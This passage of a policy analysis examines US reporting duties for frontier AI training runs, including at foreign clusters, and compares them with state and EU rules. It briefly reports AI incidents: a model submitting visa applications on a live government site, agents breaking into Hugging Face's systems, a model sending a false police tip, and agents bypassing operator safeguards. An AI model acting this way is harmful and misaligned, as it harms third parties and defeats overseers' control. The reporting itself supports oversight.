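A duty can be lawful but hard to enforce. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a country may often apply its laws to events abroad, but may not exercise its power on another country's territory without permission. American officials could therefore make Larkfield answer questions about a Norwegian data center, but they would need Norway's agreement to enter it.

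This would have removed one of the tools in section 705, the power to inspect premises and property. It would also have made a developer's report harder to compare with a cluster owner's, because a foreign owner would have had no duty to file one. Researchers told Transformer, a publication about AI, that they expected the US government to be less able to investigate the theft of a model abroad. It would presumably also be less able to investigate a false report.

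Host governments would often be in a stronger position. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a host country may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Some countries also forbid companies to give certain business information to foreign authorities. In a 1987 case involving French aircraft makers, the Supreme Court held that such a law does not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence. If the host country had such a law, Larkfield could have had to break one country's law to obey the other's.

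Still, much of the evidence about a training run is where the developer is. Larkfield would have the code, the logs, the invoices and usually a copy of the weights. Its engineers would know what they had trained, and BIS could take their sworn testimony. If Larkfield defied a subpoena, the government could go to federal court in any district where the company is located or does business. A foreign subsidiary with no presence in the United States would be much harder to bring before an American judge, although courts do order American parent companies to hand over foreign records they control.

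Officials could also have looked for outside evidence. Satellite photographs can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Export licenses are more useful. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes how the United States can attach conditions to the licenses that foreign buyers need for American chips. In return for the chips, the US government could ask a foreign data center to allow inspections or identify its largest American tenants.

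The United States has used similar leverage for taxes. Americans have had to report their foreign bank accounts since the 1970s, but many did not, partly because the government had little chance of finding out. In 2010 Congress told foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States, and many banks now report them. A reporting duty on AI developers would be easier to enforce than one on millions of account holders, because there are few developers and their training runs are expensive. But a report from the cluster's owner would still be the best check on the developer's own report.

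### Stargate UAE

The most prominent foreign cluster for an American developer is in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025) as a data center with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts would open in 2026. It is part of a larger campus that the Emirati AI company G42 is building. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would reserve its computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

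Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings are complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, the testing done before a data center opens. As of late November, Epoch AI listed no working computing capacity there.

Once the chips are running, the cluster will be well over the proposed rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will be equivalent to 253,000 H100 chips, or about 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. If the two buildings are the same size, each would exceed the threshold, so it would not matter whether BIS counted them as one cluster. At 40 percent of its 16-bit maximum, the first phase could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The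 full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects around January 2028, could do so in about a day and a half.

If the proposed rule were in force, OpenAI would have to report training a large model at Stargate UAE, because it is an American company. It is much less clear who would have to report the cluster itself. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, and G42 is not a covered US person. Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project* describes a site that G42 builds and OpenAI operates jointly with Oracle, an American cloud company. OpenAI or Oracle might count as possessing the cluster, or as having helped develop it, depending on contracts that are not public.

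The cloud rules would not fill this gap. G42 is a foreign provider, and Oracle, if it supplied the computing, would be an American provider serving an American customer. If OpenAI and Oracle both concluded that they did not possess the cluster, and OpenAI used it only to run finished models, one of the largest clusters outside the United States might have gone unreported.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI plans to train its leading models in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's announcement describes Stargate as "frontier-scale compute capacity", which could include training, but it emphasizes that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles. That suggests inference, which means running a finished model for users. Distance matters for inference because users have to wait for the answer, while Brookings notes that training depends far less on location. Converge Digest lists fast inference and scientific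 discovery among the planned uses.

OpenAI already offers some customers inference on chips inside the Emirates, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. This service presumably uses another data center for now. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* finds that most new AI deals in the Gulf are about applying existing technology rather than building the most advanced models.

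Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between inference and training, because generating a model's attempts at tasks is much the same work as answering users. A developer could spread that work over distant data centers and send the results back to update the weights. BIS did not specify whether the operations used to generate the attempts would count as training. If they did, a site built for inference could contribute to a reportable run without hosting the main part of it.

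War has made the site's future less certain. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first phase is likely to continue, with added protection, while the rest of the campus may become a network of data centers across the country. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

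A dispersed campus would be harder to describe as one cluster, but a developer's duty would still depend on the total operations in its training run. That would matter more if American developers moved more of their training abroad, and they have reasons to consider it. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and says American companies are exploring whether to move some of their computing overseas. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are competing to host it.

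## What became of the duties after January 2025?

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction to make AI developers report. BIS never finalized its quarterly rule. Section 705, the legal authority for both, stayed in force because only Congress can repeal a statute. Congress has since let it lapse once, for about six weeks in 2025, and it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

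### What Trump revoked and what he left

Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once with Executive Order 14148. In its introduction he criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but did not discuss AI. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he described the AI policies he was revoking as barriers to American innovation.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, along with the interim thresholds for models and clusters. From then on, no presidential order required the Commerce Department to ask anyone about a training run, whether in the United States or abroad.

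The revocation had less effect on the companies' obligations, because their duty to answer the 2024 survey came from section 705 and BIS's survey regulations. A company that had still not answered on 20 January 2025 could not have used the revocation alone as an excuse. However, the new administration seems very unlikely to have prosecuted anyone for not answering.

Trump also left in place Executive Order 13603, through which Obama had delegated the power to require information from companies. Commerce could therefore have sent AI companies a new mandatory survey the next day without a new executive order, provided it defined a purpose connected with national defense. A standing duty to report every quarter would still have needed a rule.

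In Executive Order 14179, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI. There was little to rescind in this case, because the survey was a year old and a proposed rule has no legal force. It is unclear whether the reviewers ever made a formal decision about the proposal.

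### Could BIS have finished in time?

The comment period on the AI proposal closed on 11 October 2024, which left BIS 101 days to finalize the rule before the inauguration. That would have been fast for a federal rule, but BIS finalized another one on a similar schedule. It proposed restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars on 26 September 2024, two weeks after the AI proposal, and published the final version on 16 January 2025. BIS has not explained why it did not finalize the AI rule as quickly.

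A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order. Its legal force would have come from the DPA, so it would have survived the order's revocation, and BIS would normally have had to propose a repeal and take comments. Trump could have delayed the rule in the meantime. On his first day he told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and not to issue new ones until one of his appointees approved them.

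Congress could have acted faster under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber, with the president's signature, cancel a recent rule, including one from the last months of the previous administration. The agency then can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If BIS had finished the rule in January 2025 and Congress had cancelled it, a later administration would have a harder time bringing the duty back than it would now.

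### Did BIS withdraw the proposed rule?

BIS never finalized the rule, but it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the rule or just stopped working on it. The evidence that there was no final rule is fairly strong, because BIS would have had to publish one and the largest AI companies would have had to start filing reports. The evidence on withdrawal is much weaker.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), has docket number 240905-0231 and Regulation Identifier Number (RIN) 0694-AJ55. In February 2026 an unofficial database, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, listed only the proposal under that docket number. But the number begins with a date, 5 September 2024, and Commerce usually gives each new document its own number, so a withdrawal notice could be filed under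 a different one. AGORA also lists the rule as not finalized, but that listing is from a copy made in November 2024, when Biden was still president.

The RIN is more useful because it normally stays the same from the first proposal to the end of the process. Agencies use it in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in preparation. According to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), a withdrawn rule appears under "Completed Actions". A rule still in development appears under "Long-Term Actions" if the agency does not expect to act on it within 12 months.

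The missing record is therefore the entry for RIN 0694-AJ55 in the 2025 and 2026 editions. Both editions matter because each lists a withdrawn rule only if the agency withdrew it after the previous edition. If BIS withdrew the rule in 2025, the 2026 edition might not mention it. If neither edition mentions the rule, the question remains open, since agencies do not have to list rules that concern military or foreign affairs functions.

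In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a separate rule on AI chip exports. The withdrawal did not affect the reporting rule.

Whether the proposal is still open makes no difference to companies, because they owe no quarterly reports either way. It matters slightly more to a future administration, because BIS could in principle finalize an open proposal using the comments from 2024. BIS would have to replace the parts of its explanation that relied on the 2023 order, and a court might object to a record that was several years old. BIS would also want to reconsider the thresholds, which date from 2023. With those changes, finalizing the old proposal might have little advantage over starting a new one.

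The current administration has another reason not to revive the rule. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate whenever they issue a new one. He exempted rules on national security functions, so BIS might have avoided this requirement, but it would have had to argue that an AI reporting rule qualified.

### What happened to the answers from 2024?

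The companies' answers to the 2024 survey do not appear to be public. Those companies were supposed to provide updates under the quarterly rule, so without the rule the updates never became due. BIS would have had to send another survey to get them, and it is unclear whether it did.

BIS probably still has the companies' answers, since federal agencies generally can't destroy records without approval from the National Archives. The answers would be of limited use now, because a company that described its plans in early 2024 did so a year before the release of any model known to have passed the threshold.

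Officials must still keep the answers confidential even though the order was revoked, because that duty comes from section 705(d) of the DPA, not from the order. An official who leaked an answer today would risk prosecution under the DPA, though the head of BIS could make an exception for the national defense.

If section 705 itself expired, its confidentiality provision would expire too, and protection for the companies' answers would be less certain. The Trade Secrets Act would still give companies some protection. It is a permanent criminal law that forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The Freedom of Information Act also has a permanent exemption for confidential commercial information.

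Section 707 of the DPA, which does not expire, also protects companies. It shields anyone who complies with an order or regulation under the Act from liability for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, if a customer sued a developer for including details in its survey answers that it had promised the customer to keep secret, the developer could use section 707 as a defense.

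### Does section 705 expire with the rest of the Act?

Congress has never made most of the DPA permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the only four provisions without an expiry date, all in title 50 of the U.S. Code: sections 4514 (limits on wage and price controls), 4557 (protection from liability), 4558 (voluntary agreements between companies) and 4565 (reviews of foreign investment). Section 705, which is section 4555 in the code, is not on the list, so it expires with the rest.

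The last long extension of the Act's powers ran out on 30 September 2025. Since then Congress has renewed them three times, each for a few months.

| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defense act for 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Stopgap spending law | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense act for 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap spending law | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

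The gap between the first two rows is the lapse. Congress ended it in the law that reopened the government after a shutdown (U.S. Congress, *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs*, 2025). The only other lapse in the past 40 years was much longer, lasting from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War.

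Congress acted four weeks early to prevent a second lapse on 30 September 2026. The extension, which appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), only replaces one date with another. The Senate passed the stopgap law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to Smith (2026) in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*.

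### What a lapse would do to a reporting duty

During a lapse, BIS's survey regulations and Obama's delegation formally remain, but the president no longer has the power they depend on. BIS can still ask companies for information but can't require them to answer.

Under the quarterly rule, Larkfield, the invented California company, would have owed its third notice on 15 October 2025, two weeks into the lapse. Unless Congress had restored the power retroactively, Larkfield could have legally skipped that notice. The damage would have been small, because BIS could have sent a survey with the same questions after 12 November. A lapse as long as the one in 1990 would have covered at least three quarterly notices, which is more than enough time to plan and finish a large training run without reporting it.

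A company that had broken the rule before the lapse would still have been liable. Under a general federal law, the end of a temporary statute does not cancel penalties for offenses committed while it was in force, unless the statute provides otherwise.

The same problem could affect ordinary surveys this month. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon began surveying about 500 companies on what holds back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense industry. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reports that the survey is based on section 705. If the section expires on 11 December, BIS will be unable to compel answers from companies that have not yet replied.

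The survey also shows that the administration does not object to the power itself and uses other parts of the Act even more actively. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has been spending $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The money remains available until September 2027, but the department can commit it in this way only while the Act is in force. This gives the White House a strong reason to want another extension, which would almost certainly cover section 705 along with the rest of the Act.

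### The bill to renew the Act until 2031

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and two Democrats. Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 7688* (2026) dates the introduction to 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a bill this long takes more than a day to write.

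The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill on 15 April by 41 votes to 0. It would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would also make three changes to the government's power to collect information:

- The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
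- The maximum fine for breaching confidentiality would rise by the same amount.
- The president could not use the information to obtain sensitive personal details, meaning those that could seriously harm or embarrass someone if they leaked.

Congress set the $10,000 fine in 1992, when it was worth about $23,000 in today's money, so the increase would far exceed inflation. But the higher fine would still be less than 0.1% of the estimated $140 million cost to an AI developer of a training run of 10^26 operations.

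The increase may also change less than it seems. A general law on criminal fines already allows fines of up to $200,000 for organizations convicted of an offense that carries up to a year in prison, unless the statute defining the offense exempts it. If that law applies to section 705, a court could already fine a company more than the bill's new maximum. Possible prison terms for executives would remain the stronger threat.

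None of the three changes deals with who has to answer or where they are, so the bill would leave open whether BIS can demand reports on an American company's training abroad. The limit on personal details might affect some of the information BIS could ask for, such as the names of employees with access to a model's weights.

Outside section 705, the bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee of officials that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would study how technologies such as AI and semiconductors affect the national defense. The reports Biden wanted would have been useful to it, but the bill would not require them.

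The bill would also let the president use his power over defense orders under Title I only to deal with a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A threat like Hegseth's would then need an emergency to justify it, though presidents usually have dozens of declared emergencies in force and might find one that fits. The bill would not apply this condition to section 705.

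By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Supporters had also tried to attach the renewal to the defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. One amendment from June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add the text of the Modernization Act. French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Financial Services Committee, offered a much simpler one, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives), which would change the expiry year from 2026 to 2031 and leave the fines unchanged. It is unclear whether either amendment survived.

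Congress may well give the Act another short extension. Stopgap funding for most federal agencies also runs out on 11 December, so Congress has to pass a spending law to avoid a shutdown, and its last two stopgap laws both extended the Act.

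## Does any rule do the same job now?

No rule in force in December 2026 requires an American developer to tell the US government that it is training a very large model, whether in the United States or abroad. Federal officials test some models before release under a formally voluntary arrangement. California has a binding law, but most of the reports it requires are due when a company releases a model or after a serious incident. The nearest equivalent to the proposed rule is in the EU, where a developer may have to notify the European Commission before it finishes training a model it plans to sell there.

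### Thirty days' access under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an order on AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers can show the government their most capable models.

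A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that this period comes before the release to partners, not to the public, so officials see the model somewhat earlier than the term "pre-release access" suggests.

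That is still late compared with the proposed rule. Suppose Larkfield, the invented California company, trains a model from June to September and shares it with partners in mid-November. Under the framework, the government would get access in mid-October at the earliest. Under the proposed rule, Larkfield would have told BIS about its plans by mid-April.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of hacking ability. Austin and Barsky, of the law firm Holland & Knight, warn in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) that this leaves developers unsure what would trigger federal interest. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, developers could have worked out for themselves whether a model counted. The tests can catch an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But they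 cover only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens and mediocre at finding software flaws would not count.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have required permits anyway without a statute authorizing them, and the order invokes none. A reporting requirement would have been easier to justify, because section 705 already lets the government require answers to its questions.

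The order does not mention where a developer trains or what country it is from. Larkfield could bring in a model from Norway on the same terms as one from Texas, or keep both to itself.

### Is the review really voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and wrote that the government had requested this. It got approval for a broad launch in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that the program is now voluntary "in name only".

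The center is a progressive think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as a licensing system in practice.

Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The framework may also include questions about training, but outsiders cannot check.

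The government's legal power to restrict a model is doubtful. Under export control law, giving a foreign person in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this is a strained basis for restricting a chatbot, because "potential access" to answers that do not exist yet is not a release of technology. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden administration rule that BIS rescinded in May 2025.

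The administration has therefore ended up with a more intrusive power than the reporting duty it dropped. The proposed rule would not have let BIS delay a launch. The Center for American Progress similarly calls the requirements in Biden's order small next to the program Trump has assembled. But the new power doesn't take effect until a company wants to release something. As far as the public knows, Larkfield could train a model in Norway and use it only in its own laboratory without dealing with the framework.

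### Reports after something goes wrong

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the announcement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

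It is unclear how binding this is. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called reporting a national security obligation, but that its statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned a Pentagon official to build a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Their 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

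The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. These practices are the most relevant federal guidance on training so far. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that they cover a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and bypasses its operator's safeguards, even if no outsider is affected. The practices also set up channels for reporting near-misses.

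A company that followed all of this advice would report its accidents but would not have to report a training run that went smoothly, however large, even though smooth runs produce the most capable models.

The accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September would not replace Defense Production Act reporting either. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that it may later "make sense to codify these steps", but none of the steps the article describes involves notifying the government about training.

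### A proposal to report on AI that builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a binding duty that would apply during development. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), recommends that leading developers send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report material changes within four business days. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the idea in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while the task force was still deciding how the government should deal with developers.

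The quarterly schedule and confidentiality resemble those in the proposed rule, and the short deadline for changes is close to what several commenters wanted from BIS in 2024. But the subject is different. Officials would learn how much AI systems were contributing to the design, coding and testing of a new model, which affects how soon the next one arrives. They might not learn how large a training run was or where it took place. A company that trained an enormous model with ordinary methods could have less to disclose than one that made rapid progress through thousands of small automated experiments.

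Such a duty would apply to the company, so in principle it could cover an American developer's work abroad. Whether it covered foreign subsidiaries would depend on how Congress defined a covered developer. The same drafting choice left a gap in BIS's rule. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also wants Congress to legislate on the risks of automated AI research, but neither proposal is law.

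### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is the same threshold Biden set, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

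A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but starting does not trigger a notice. The main duties are these:

- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and how it protects unreleased weights.
- Any frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. A large one must add summaries of its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.
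- Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- A large developer must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

The last of these comes closest to the proposed rule. The reporting is regular and confidential, and it can cover a model the company has never released. But a developer sends only a summary of its own risk assessment, and doesn't have to state how much computing it used, where it trained the model or what it plans to train next. The reporting also applies only once a model exists.

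The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research group GovAI. GovAI wants laws like this one to cover near-misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

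California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine under section 705 is $10,000, but that section also allows prison sentences.

The operations threshold is becoming a problem for California as well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. A model below that line is not a frontier model under SB 53, so its release requires no report. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The legislature told a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to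 influence AI policy in other states and abroad.

SB 53 does not limit its definitions to companies or machines in California. If Larkfield trained its model in Norway and released it to Californians, it would have to file the same reports as if it had trained in San Diego. A state has less authority over events elsewhere than Congress does, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. Rules about a model sold in California seem defensible on similar grounds. California would have a much weaker case for demanding reports from a Texas company that trains in Norway and sells nothing in California.

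### New York's version starts in January

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has to report to New York yet.

The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it does not require developers to announce a training run.

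The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The cluster's location therefore matters little for a commercial model, because New Yorkers will be using it. The law would not apply to a model that Larkfield trains in Norway and uses only in California.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counted three states with laws of this kind by August. Trump wants Congress to override such laws. In December 2025 he ordered his advisers to work on a single federal policy that would preempt state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) covers a House draft from June that would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. In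 October the press reported on a draft federal bill from Anthropic, and ARI objected to its preemption terms, among others. Congress does not seem to have passed either bill by early December 2026, and the state laws still stand.

### Telling Brussels before training ends

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training one takes more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission. Vladimir Nesov's guess of 7 × 10^25 operations for one series of Claude models would put them well over the European threshold but under California's and BIS's.

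The developer has two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can apply before training ends because, according to the Act's introductory text, developers have to allocate computing in advance and so can tell early how large a model will be. Larkfield, planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, would know before training started that its model would meet the threshold.

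This makes the European notice the only binding one that might reach a government during training. It requires much less information than BIS wanted. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold. It must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing and time used in training, and the Commission can request this documentation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

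The duty applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It doesn't matter whether Larkfield uses a cluster in Norway, Texas or Abu Dhabi, or whether it registers a subsidiary to do the training. The European test therefore closes the largest gap in BIS's proposal.

The EU AI Act leaves a different gap, because a developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe does not have to notify anyone. The Act also does not generally apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that has not decided whether to launch in Europe could argue that it does not have to give notice yet. The Act's introductory text also excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that used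 its best model only to speed up its own research might fit that description.

For the US government, the European rule is a poor substitute for a US one, because notices go to the European Commission and the US has no right to see them. US officials can read the Commission's public list of models with systemic risk, but the law protects trade secrets from disclosure.

### Why the chip rule concerns other companies

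The export rule of November 2026 applies to computing in foreign data centers, but it targets customers headquartered in China and certain other countries. It requires suppliers and data centers to perform "robust due diligence on their customers" (as quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

If Larkfield rents from a Norwegian data center, the data center's owner may have to establish who Larkfield is and who controls it. The rule is meant to leave American developers alone, so once the owner learns that Larkfield belongs to Californians, it has no reason to ask more and no duty to find out what Larkfield is training.

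BIS could have built on these checks, for example by adding a question about training to the reports that suppliers file on some chip deliveries to American users, but so far it has not.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Who reports? | At what stage? | Binding? | Does it follow an American developer to a foreign cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's proposed rule (2024) | US persons training with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large cluster | Up to six months before training, then every quarter | It would have been | Yes, but not to an independent foreign subsidiary |
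| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No | Only if the developer takes part |
| Unpublished review framework | Unknown, but OpenAI and Anthropic have felt its effects | Before release, perhaps earlier | Not formally | Unknown |
| White House demand for incident reports | AI companies | After an incident | The task force says so, but has named no penalty | No announced limit on location |
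| ARI's proposal | Leading developers | Every quarter, and after material changes | It would be | Probably, depending on the definitions |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large ones | At release, after serious incidents, and every three months on internal use | Yes | Yes, if the company or model has a link to California |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Mainly at release and after incidents | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
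| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass the threshold | Yes | Yes, if the model is for the EU market |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers, mainly | Before or at delivery | Yes | No |

### What officials miss without reports during training

Reports before release are better for some purposes. Testing a half-trained model reveals little about what the finished one will do, so tests for dangerous abilities are most useful near the end of training. Direct access to the model also lets officials run their own tests, whereas BIS would have received only the results a company already had.

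Other information arrives too late or never, most clearly when a company never releases a model. Rugaber and colleagues report that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The public heard about it because OpenAI was close to launching. If a company stops earlier, or never intends to launch, no countdown to release begins, but the model still exists on its servers. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have known about the run from the start and could have asked what became of the weights.

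Notice 30 days before launch may also come too late to protect a model's weights. A thief can copy them as soon as they are worth copying, well before release. Officials can suggest better security when they get the notice, but by then the weights may have sat in a poorly guarded building for months. This matters more abroad, where American officials can't inspect the building and may not otherwise know that an American company's most valuable model is inside.

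The government also loses time to prepare. If BIS had known in April that a much larger model was due in the autumn, it could have warned the agencies that defend power grids and hospitals. Those agencies might have recruited testers and fixed old software. Thirty days is enough to find a flaw in software that power companies use, but often not enough to repair it at every company.

Training reports would not have solved every problem. In July 2026, for example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, Hoefer writes, and told the police in early October. A quarterly notice about training would not have revealed the tip sooner, because the company did not know about it. Incident reports and better monitoring are the right tools for such cases.

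### The case for leaving it voluntary

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that the government gets more from them than it could demand. Section 705 probably does not let officials take and test a model. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI center do so since 2024, and other leading companies later agreed to do the same. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that sharing models a few weeks before release requires "no new legislation and no novel legal authority". It also fears that any mandatory checkpoint will become a political tool for later administrations.

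Voluntary reporting may also be more candid. An engineer is more likely to describe an embarrassing failure in full to a partner than to a regulator, and Hoefer notes that a frank incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident. Voluntary practices can change quickly too. NIST and its partners published theirs within days of the visa disclosures, while BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose a rule.

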